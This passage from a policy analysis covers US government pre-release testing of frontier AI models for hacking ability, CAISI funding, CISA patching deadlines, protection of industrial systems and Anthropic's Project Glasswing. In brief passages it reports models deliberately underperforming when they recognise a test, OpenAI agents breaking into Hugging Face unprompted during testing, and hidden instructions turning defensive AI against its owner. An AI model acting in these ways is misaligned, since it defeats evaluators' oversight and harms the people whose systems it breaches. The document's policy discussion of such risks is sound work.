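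Tests also stop distinguishing between the best models once those models complete nearly every task, and they are close to doing so on AISI's longest tasks. The NSA then has to write harder tasks and decide whether to raise the threshold. Raising it would exempt models as capable as Mythos Preview, even though they would be as dangerous as before to anyone who hasn't patched their software. If the threshold stays the same, more and more models will qualify and the testers' workload will grow. According to Politico, as cited by Semafor, the vetting would cover only top-tier models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. That would limit the workload, but it could let through a cheap model that is as good at hacking as last year's best.

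The tools around a model affect its score too. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that testers have to try many set-ups to find a model's highest ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its work to see whether it really solved a problem, guessed by brute force or failed because the task itself was faulty. Thirty days is not long for this, and someone may build better tools soon after release. The threshold should therefore leave a margin, because a model with a low score may be more capable than the tests showed.

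Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. IAPS warns that some change their answers on purpose, which could make a capable model look weak. Rosen and Covino say that existing methods cannot properly measure what a model is inclined to do or how well its safeguards work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. A benchmark of hacking skill would have shown that they might be able to do this, but not that they would do it unprompted.

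Some laws and bills avoid these problems by setting a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. De Mooy gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations in the previous federal policy and in a California bill, and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Developers know how much computation they plan to use before training starts. But methods become more efficient, and further training after the main run can add dangerous abilities with little computation. De Mooy suggests using computation only to decide which models to test. This seems right, because developers would know in advance whether to expect a review, and judgments about danger would be based on the test.

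### The secret framework

An official announced on 3 August that the framework was final, and the White House planned to meet companies about it the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House did not release the document, the measures it uses or the date when companies would start using it. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details.

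In September the framework was still secret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part, so outsiders can't conclude anything from a company's silence.

CAISI has its own voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and the three companies that joined in May, according to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA uses CAISI's results in its decisions or whether a developer has to go through two reviews.

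Testers have good reasons to keep their questions secret. Developers could train on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. Such training may partly explain Astra's much lower score on recent flaws. Attackers could also learn from detailed results which kinds of system a new model breaks most easily.

Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy on other grounds. He argues that the scheme's real value is to give the government a head start on new attacks and defences, which it would want to keep private, and that AI testing is so immature that there is little to hide. The first argument is reasonable, but the second works better as an argument for publishing, since releasing a document with little in it would do no harm. He also accepts that a secret process does not inspire confidence, and points out that nobody tests cars or medicines that way.

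De Mooy still wants the government to publish the rules of the process, including the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also asks for written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided. She argues that the case of GPT-5.6 showed why the time limit matters, because nobody outside could say when the review period started, what would justify extending it or what happened when it ended. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

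De Mooy compares the scheme with export controls. For decades, the government has published the technical thresholds for these controls, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore work out their duties without seeing any secrets.

The comparison is good but not exact. A company can read a key length off a specification, but a model's hacking ability has to be measured by testing, and a published score means little if the test is secret. A threshold can also be described in words, as OpenAI did when it published its definition of "Critical", but readers can interpret a word such as "hardened" differently, so words alone would leave borderline cases open. A public description with a few worked examples would still be far more useful to a developer than no description.

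A public threshold might tempt developers to keep their models just below it. The public would benefit if a company did this by making its model worse at hacking. But a company might only make its model look worse on the test. That risk is a good reason to classify the tasks, but not the threshold.

### Models that companies use only themselves

The order ties early access to a planned release, so it doesn't reach models that a company keeps for its own staff. IAPS notes that developers run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them to the public. Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate agreements that also cover internally used models, because the existing agreements seem to apply only to models meant for release.

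The Hugging Face break-in supports the case for government testing before release, because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the break-in began during a test, and government testers would run the same risk. The developers' test environments were not secure enough, so CAISI's would need to be more secure.

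Developers produce far more internal versions of a model than any agency could test. A workable rule might require a test before a model gets broad access to the company's own systems or the internet, since that is when it can start to do damage.

So far the government has only offered advice. On 16 October NIST, CAISI's parent institute, joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them in detail. Under the practices, companies should give agents as few permissions as possible, assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and be able to shut them down quickly. The practices also cover reporting incidents to the government. They are well suited to what went wrong in July, but the company's own leadership decides when it is safe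 to resume after an incident.

### Accrediting independent testers

Rosen and Covino also propose a federal system for accrediting private testers, with standards for how much access developers must give them. The government could require accredited testing for some purposes, such as selling to federal agencies, or let customers decide how much it matters to them.

Demand for such testers is growing. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). However, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that developers can limit what outside testers see and can stop using them. Accreditation would help customers recognise a competent tester, but it would do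 little about a tester's fear of losing a client unless it came with rules on access and on who chooses and pays the tester.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres as testers instead, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. They would check the assessments, and government agencies would keep the final decision. But the centres the Federation names already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be good at finding technical errors in the NSA's benchmark, but those contracts would leave them less well placed to criticise how the agency uses the results.

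Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is true for classified tests, at least for now, but most of the work does not need classified information. AISI publishes many of its cyber results, and Irregular's tests of Astra used ordinary software and devices.

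Accreditation also depends on experts agreeing on what a good test looks like. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight. Checking only whether the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake made along the way. An accreditation scheme started now would probably certify testers for using methods that will soon be out of date, so research on testing should come first, or at least proceed alongside accreditation.

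### CAISI's legal basis and budget

Rosen and Covino argue that CAISI has most of the federal government's expertise in frontier AI but no law of its own. They want Congress to pass one and to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The Institute for Progress also estimated $84 million, after listing the tasks that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives CAISI and calculating the staff costs for each. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, running tests and following the field $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry $10.2 million, and bringing in experts $3.5 million. Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing make up the rest.

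| Proposal or budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress's funding for 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| House bill H.R. 9363, June 2026 | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, minimal version | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress, all Action Plan tasks | $84 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte, sponsor of H.R. 9363 | Close to $100 million |

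The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a larger centre with its own secure computing, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The Associated Press puts CAISI's current budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so $84 million would make the two budgets roughly equal.

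The estimate looks reasonable for the tasks it covers, but it does not cover everything its supporters want. Rosen and Covino would also have CAISI test models for loss of control and the ability to automate AI research, and test how well safeguards work. The Action Plan also predates the June order. This additional work would presumably raise the cost.

Most of the money would go to staff. By the Institute's formula, computing would cost a little under $6 million, enough for more than 60,000 attempts on a simulated network at AISI's $85 a run. Skilled staff are harder to get than computing power. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more resources and that experts can easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

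H.R. 9363 would put CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, offered an amendment to raise the bill's authorised funding from $20 million to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill would only authorise this spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate bill. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) leaves the question of further powers to a study that the Commerce Secretary "may" conduct.

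More money would not solve CAISI's other problems. In April it hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the order, De Mooy writes. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. (CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence".)

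A law could address some of these problems by giving the director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to publish at least a summary of each assessment. Both changes would cost almost nothing. Without them, the $84 million centre could do excellent work that neither Congress nor the public would see.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main proposals. Two bills would go well beyond the order.

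| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the model | Government; NSA director decides what is covered | NSA | Independent auditors |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of access | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | No fixed review before release |
| Can the government stop a release? | Not under section 3 | Usually, until the developer follows NSA's recommendations | Yes, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |

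Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It comes close to licensing, although a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on audits and incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the act's emergency powers also cover models that a company uses internally. The Commerce Secretary could therefore restrict a model before the company planned to release it. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a third approach, in which NIST would lead the testing.

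NSA review before release could catch a dangerous model in time, but it would concentrate even more power in an agency that already works in secret. Audits are easier to open to the public and cover a company's behavior all year, but they may happen after the model is out. A law could combine the two, with a short government test before release and audits for everything else.

Obernolte still hoped in late November to pass a wider AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse. The wider bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her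 new version would let states keep their own stricter AI laws.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump, who has favoured letting the companies police themselves. Measures on CAISI's legal status and budget have support in both parties and from his science adviser, so they are more likely to become law than compulsory testing.

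## Deciding which systems to protect first

Testing can warn officials about a dangerous model, but people still have to fix the systems it could attack. There are too few skilled people to do this everywhere before attackers get comparable models, so some systems will have to wait. Defensive prioritisation means choosing which ones. A government decides which organisations get help first, and each organisation decides which of its flaws to fix first. Both decisions have to be made well, because a water company that gets generous help can still waste it on flaws that nobody will ever exploit.

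### Which organisations get help first

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 lists four groups of systems in this order:

1. National security systems, such as those for classified information, intelligence and military command
2. The Department of War's systems
3. The systems of civilian federal agencies
4. The systems of state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators, with rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples

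All four groups on the list have the same 30-day deadline, and nothing in the Federal Register text makes one wait for another, even though the list looks like a ranking. But officials have to do more for federal systems. They must "prioritize the cyber defense" of those systems, while for everyone else CISA must only "facilitate access" to tools and services. The order also directs the White House budget office to look for existing grant money, but only for applicants who develop AI tools for finding flaws, so a utility would benefit later, if at all.

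The military and intelligence agencies have their own security staff, so protecting a classified network takes little away from a rural hospital. But civilian agencies and local operators compete for help from CISA, which is still replacing the staff it lost.

CISA turned to federal agencies first. The day after Trump signed the order, its acting director, Nick Andersen, promised federal partners access to an AI platform by the end of the week, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. He also promised binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian agencies. At least one of them was expected to cover the security of large language models, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026), but the directive CISA issued on 10 June, BOD 26-04, covers patching ordinary software.

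CISA cannot issue such a directive to a hospital or a water company. It "strongly encouraged" states, local governments and infrastructure operators to follow BOD 26-04 anyway, according to AFCEA, a professional association for defence technology. The next day, WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, sent utilities a summary titled *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* (2026).

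Local operators got more direct help in October, when the White House launched Project Lifeline 250. The project offers free cybersecurity assistance to hospitals in South Carolina and copies an earlier scheme for water systems in Texas (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*). If free help expands one state and one industry at a time, it will take years to reach everyone. Also in October, CISA published a strategy that focuses more sharply on critical infrastructure and starts with a year-long review of the agency's own services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

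### The case for helping local operators sooner

A simple calculation shows how much cheap attacks endanger small operators. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe a criminal who wants the most profit from many victims and doesn't care which ones. An attack is worth trying when

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt

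Suppose a small hospital would pay a $20,000 ransom. If an attempt takes an expert a week and costs $10,000, the criminal needs to succeed at least half the time to break even. If an attempt costs $85, the price of one of UK AISI's full test runs, one success in 235 attempts is enough. The ransom and the expert's fee are invented, but the effect does not depend on the exact figures. Zhuo and colleagues add that an attacker who gets into a neglected system may be able to use it to reach more important ones.

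Help also achieves more where security is poor. In one day, a specialist can remove most of the easy ways into a utility that has default passwords and a control panel on the open internet, but would achieve very little in a day at the NSA.

There are good arguments for protecting the government's own systems first. The government can order its agencies to act, while a utility can ignore its advice. There are also too many local operators to visit individually, and the failure of a military command system during a war could be worse than the failure of several water plants. These arguments support keeping military systems at the top, but they are weaker reasons for putting every civilian agency ahead of every hospital. For example, an agency that publishes statistics can wait longer for protection than a hospital that would have to turn away ambulances if its systems failed.

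The order's three examples do not all need the same amount of help. In ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026), the American Bankers Association welcomed the order and asked for timely threat information and tools for community banks, but its president also said that banks "already invest heavily" in protecting their customers. Few rural water companies could say the same, so they should probably come before the banks.

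Tools alone would not help them much. Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful models and harnesses, as it did with free security tools before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and to add training and worked examples. It cites Project Glasswing, whose participants used Mythos Preview to find about 23,000 possible flaws in open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 of them as serious. A utility with one part-time IT worker could produce the same kind of list but would not know which entries mattered. Aspen Digital would send help through existing local groups, such as university cybersecurity clinics and state volunteer corps. This is better than sending federal staff, because the volunteers live nearby and CISA has few people to spare.

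### Which flaws to fix first

Suppose an organisation has 400 known flaws and can fix 100 of them this month. It estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each flaw if nobody fixes it.

| Number of flaws | Chance of exploitation for each | Expected exploitations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| **400 in total** | | **4.2** |

A team that fixes 100 of the 400 flaws at random will, on average, prevent a quarter of the 4.2 exploitations, or about 1.05. A team that fixes the 100 flaws most likely to be exploited (the top 20 and the next 80) will prevent 3.6, more than three times as many for the same amount of work. The exploitation rate in this example, about 1% (4.2 out of 400), is fairly realistic, since it is close to the share of newly catalogued flaws that attackers used in 2025.

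Real organisations can get estimates like these from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which gives each flaw a probability that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) also mentions a newer NIST measure that estimates whether attackers have already used a flaw. Both measures describe attackers in general, so a team has to adjust them for its own network. Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse, should eventually offer a ranking too.

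Likelihood is only half of the calculation, because some attacks do far more damage than others. Suppose one of the 300 unlikely flaws is in the system that controls the chemicals at a water plant, where an attack would cause $50 million of damage. An attack through any other flaw would cost $100,000. Multiplying chance by damage gives the expected loss:

| Flaw | Chance | Damage | Expected loss |
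|---|---|---|---|
| Water plant | 0.2% | $50 million | $100,000 |
| One of the top 20 | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| One of the next 80 | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Any other unlikely flaw | 0.2% | $100,000 | $200 |

The water plant's flaw moves from the bottom group to the top. If the team fixes it in place of one of the 80, the number of attacks prevented falls only slightly, from 3.6 to 3.582, but the team avoids another $98,000 in expected losses. The flaw would come first as long as an attack on the plant did more than 50 times as much damage as the other attacks.

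The damage figure is the hardest to estimate, and the plant's owner may leave most of it out of the ranking by counting only its own repairs and lost income, not the harm to the town. Governments therefore have good reason to tell operators which systems matter most to the public and to pay part of the cost of protecting them.

Ranking by likelihood works well in the example because a few flaws carry most of the risk. AI could spread the risk more evenly by letting attackers write exploits for flaws that used to take too much effort. If the chance for each of the 300 unlikely flaws rose from 0.2% to 1%, the expected number of exploitations would rise to 6.6. The same 100 fixes would then prevent 55% of them instead of 86%, so the team would need to fix flaws faster as well as choose them carefully.

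Even with the original numbers, good choices leave a lot of risk. If each of the 300 remaining flaws has an independent 0.2% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%. An organisation therefore has to plan for an intruder who gets in through a flaw it reasonably decided to leave for later.

### CISA's deadlines

BOD 26-04 is a simpler version of this kind of ranking. According to the text, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency works out how urgent a flaw is from four questions:

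- Can people on the public internet reach the system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker get total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, so the agency has to answer only the question about exposure. To do that, it needs to know what it owns. CISA (2026) therefore also requires agencies to label every system that outsiders can reach and to confirm their internet addresses every quarter.

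The four answers produce 16 combinations, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out in full. They reduce to a few rules if "total control" counts as a yes:

| Yes answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None | The next major upgrade |
| One | 14 days if attackers have already used the flaw; 60 days if the system is exposed or the attack can be automated; the next major upgrade if the only yes is total control |
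| Two | 14 days, or 60 if they are automation and total control |
| Three or four | 3 days, plus a search for intruders if attackers have already used the flaw and it gives total control |

The agency has to search for intruders because a patch does not remove someone who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the timetable in CISA's guidance. Within two hours of a flaw's appearance in the catalogue, the agency should work out whether it is affected. Over the rest of the first day, it should save evidence, apply the patch and contain the affected systems. It has to save the evidence before patching because anything in a computer's memory disappears when the machine shuts down. It should have a report by the end of the third day.

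Federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA tried the new rules on the flaws at one agency and found that 1% would need fixing in three days and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, still doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. His doubt is reasonable, because at that rate an agency with 100,000 flaws across its machines would have to fix 1,000 in three days. Organisations in general fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

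CISA gave agencies 180 days, which works out to 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. The PHP2Shell flaws came before that date. On a public web server, they would probably get a yes to all four questions. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline of 29 October, eight days after the patches came out. A three-day deadline would have fallen on 24 October, which would still have been too late for some because mass exploitation started almost at once.

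CISA's catalogue can lag behind attackers, because someone has to notice an attack before CISA can list the flaw. The directive partly allows for this by setting a three-day deadline on exposed systems for any flaw that attackers could exploit automatically to gain total control, even if nobody has used it yet.

An agency can also get more time by taking a system off the public internet. For a flaw that nobody has used yet, but that gives total control and can be exploited automatically, the deadline goes from 3 days to 60. This incentive is sensible because taking the system off the internet also helps protect it against unknown flaws. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that 76.7% of a system's flaws can get a longer deadline this way. But in CERT/CC's table, every flaw outside the catalogue of exploited ones gets more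 time, so the share should be close to 100%. Tenable, which sells software for tracking flaws, may have counted only flaws that can then wait for an upgrade.

The rules leave out two important things, and one is what the system does. "Total control" refers to the software, so a museum's ticket page and a system that pays pensions get the same deadline if the answers match. Ignoring a system's purpose makes the rules quick to apply and hard to dispute, but the water plant example shows how much that purpose can matter. CISA could add a shorter deadline for a small list of essential systems without making the rules much more complicated.

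The other is the inside of the network, where the patching deadlines are mostly longer. Help Net Security reports that CISA made them longer because intruders there mainly use stolen passwords and poor configurations, which patches don't fix. That is true, but Mythos Preview moved through a network from the inside in UK AISI's tests. CISA recommends other protections for these systems, and those protections should have deadlines too.

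### Equipment that cannot simply be patched

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Installing an update often means restarting the controller, and a water plant or power station may have only a few chances a year to do that safely. Engineers first have to check that the updated controller behaves exactly as before, because a small change in timing could damage a machine or injure someone.

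Sometimes there is no update to install. Controllers can stay in use for decades, long after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Offices have the same problem with legacy systems, old systems that an organisation still depends on, as those running old PHP versions found in October. Some older industrial equipment also obeys a command from any computer that can reach it. The equipment was designed to work this way, so there is no programming mistake for a patch to correct.

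Operators can instead make such equipment harder to reach, control who may use it and prepare to restore it.

- **Isolation** means keeping the control system off the internet and separating it from the office network, so that an employee who opens a malicious email does not give the attacker a route to the pumps. Where the office only needs readings from the plant, a one-way link can send them out and let nothing back in.
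- **Identity controls** make people prove who they are. Each worker has a separate account with only the access the job needs, and logs in with a second proof of identity that a fake website cannot steal. The maker's engineers get remote access only while they are doing a repair.
- **Recovery plans** assume that an attack succeeds. The operator keeps copies of the controllers' programs where an intruder cannot reach them, and staff practise running the plant by hand.

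A case from February 2026 shows the value of identity controls. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices at scale. The attacker reportedly used stolen login details on devices with weak passwords and no second login step. A second step would probably have stopped most of the break-ins, however good the AI was.

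Such controls would not have stopped PHP2Shell, because that attack needs no login. Isolation also tends to weaken over time as staff add connections for convenience, and a backup cannot help people who have already drunk contaminated water. Operators need all three protections, and they should still install patches when they can. For a small utility, the best first step is probably to take the control panel off the internet, which costs little and blocks many attacks.

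### What allied agencies advise

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint warning about AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. News reports differ on what the agencies expected within months. According to Regan, in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, they expected the arrival of models that can overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, they expected broad access to such models. In the passage that Regan quotes, the agencies said only that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, which is too vague to check later.

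The agencies told leaders to invest in defence, replace or patch old systems, limit access to critical ones and use AI in their own security work. The Cipher Brief notes that most of this advice is familiar, and that some outside experts did not consider the models a wholly new kind of threat. Security staff have usually asked for these measures already, but the agencies addressed boards and executives, who control budgets and can decide to replace an old system.

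The statement is less useful to small organisations, because advice to invest more does not give them the money to do so. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told Regan that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks" because many have invested too little.

Aspen Digital reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published questions for organisations to consider before they use an AI model to look for flaws in their networks. The questions are useful for anyone who might otherwise buy a tool before planning how to handle the results. An organisation with hundreds of known but unfixed flaws will gain more from fixing those than from finding new ones.

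### Letting AI do the defending

CSIS wants AI agents to watch networks all the time and repair weaknesses as they find them. GAO's report, published in November 2026 after interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts, is more cautious. It found that AI helps defenders check code and search large amounts of network data, but also that AI tools give attackers new things to attack. It lists 16 policy options without recommending any of them or ranking sectors. Seven of the options are about keeping AI security tools under control, including three on when the tools may act alone and what happens when they fail:

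- a person would have to approve any AI action with serious consequences
- organisations would keep a simpler backup, such as fixed rules or manual procedures, for critical security work
- AI that acts alone and unpredictably would stay out of consequential work until somebody had certified it

Requiring human approval reduces the speed that makes AI attractive, and an attacker's agents will keep working during the delay. A sensible compromise is to let the AI take steps that staff can easily undo, such as disconnecting a laptop, but require approval before it shuts down a server or adjusts a pump. CSIS also warns that attackers can turn a defensive AI against its owner by hiding instructions in the data it reads.

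Requiring a backup is an easy choice, because a hospital that depended on one of Anthropic's strongest models would have needed one during June's 19-day shutdown. Requiring certification is harder, because GAO found no widely accepted way to evaluate generative AI's abilities in attack or defence. Until there is one, the requirement would amount to a ban on using generative AI. That is acceptable for chemical plant controls but too strict for most office networks.

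Some proposals go further and would have AI agents test federal networks by trying to break into them. The agents could find routes through the inside of a network, where CISA's deadlines help least and the main weaknesses are stolen passwords and bad configurations. They could also repeat the test after every change, while a human team might come once a year. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need such agents to predict how attackers will behave. They would confine the agents to isolated, audited test networks and use the findings to train other agents that can only defend.

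Their caution is reasonable after July's break-in at Hugging Face, but a test network rarely contains the forgotten server or shared password that makes the real one weak. Agencies could start more safely by having a model read the settings of a live network and report mistakes without attacking anything. UK AISI used frontier models to confirm configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems at fairly low cost, according to Aspen Digital. Agencies could then let the model attack less important live networks, with staff watching and able to stop it. They would also have to guard the results closely, because a foreign intelligence service would want any list of working routes into a federal network.

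The proposal for industrial systems relies on the national laboratories, which could buy the controllers that utilities use, let AI agents attack them and test the repairs without putting anyone's water at risk. One laboratory's findings could help every utility with the same model of controller, so this is much cheaper than visiting small operators one by one. Laboratory testing would not find the mistakes that each utility made when it installed the equipment. It would also do little for controllers whose makers have gone out of business, except to show owners which ones to isolate or replace first.

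AI companies could also set aside some of their computing power for defensive research, which would be a small expense for a large company. AgentFlow's week-long search, which found ten browser flaws, took about 32,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $97,000, or just under $10,000 a flaw.

Finding flaws is already faster than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of the serious flaws found through Glasswing to open-source maintainers, who had patched only 75. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not design fixes quickly enough. The companies donating computing power would do more good if they used it to write and test patches and paid maintainers to review them.

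## Giving defenders early access to the strongest models

AI companies have already let some defenders use new models before other people can. In this arrangement, called defender-first access (sometimes differential access), selected organisations get a capable model early or with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. The aim is to let them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have a model that can find the same flaws.

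### How long a head start has to be

A head start protects people only if defenders finish the whole repair in time. For each flaw, that means

time to find + time to check + time to patch + time to install < time until attackers have an equal model

Suppose a model finds a flaw on the first day and reviewers take 30 days to confirm it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports in a 22 May update that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. If users then take 43 days to install the patch, the recent median for flaws under attack, the repair takes 87 days in total, which fits easily into six months. But if the flaw first waits three months for a reviewer, almost no time is left, and many users take longer than the median.

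In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, a little longer than the recent lag of open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on some hacking tests, only about two weeks after Anthropic announced its early-access programme. The public version of GPT-5.5 limited risky security work, so attackers did not simply get an equal model. But the length of defenders' head start then depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards, which Anthropic could not control.

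Early access can also hurt people who never update their software. Patches reveal flaws to attackers, so these people are safer with a flaw that nobody has found than with one that has a public patch. An early-access programme does the most good when it removes flaws that attackers would have found anyway and users install the patches quickly.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve members: Anthropic itself, seven other technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Members could use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source projects for flaws. More than 40 other organisations, which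 Anthropic did not name, also got access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or about $2 million per organisation. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups. This split was better suited to finding flaws than fixing them, since credits don't pay for a maintainer's time. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, again in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

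By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic's own search of open-source projects gives an idea of how reliable the model's reports are. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real flaws, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. A maintainer who received the unchecked list would therefore have to remove or downgrade about three entries in eight.

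In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move", complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, and some of the patches were not due yet, since software makers usually get 90 days. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the totals. Independent tests support Anthropic on the model's ability to write exploits. Schneier has a stronger case on finding flaws, because good tools have helped older models reproduce some of Mythos Preview's results.

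On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

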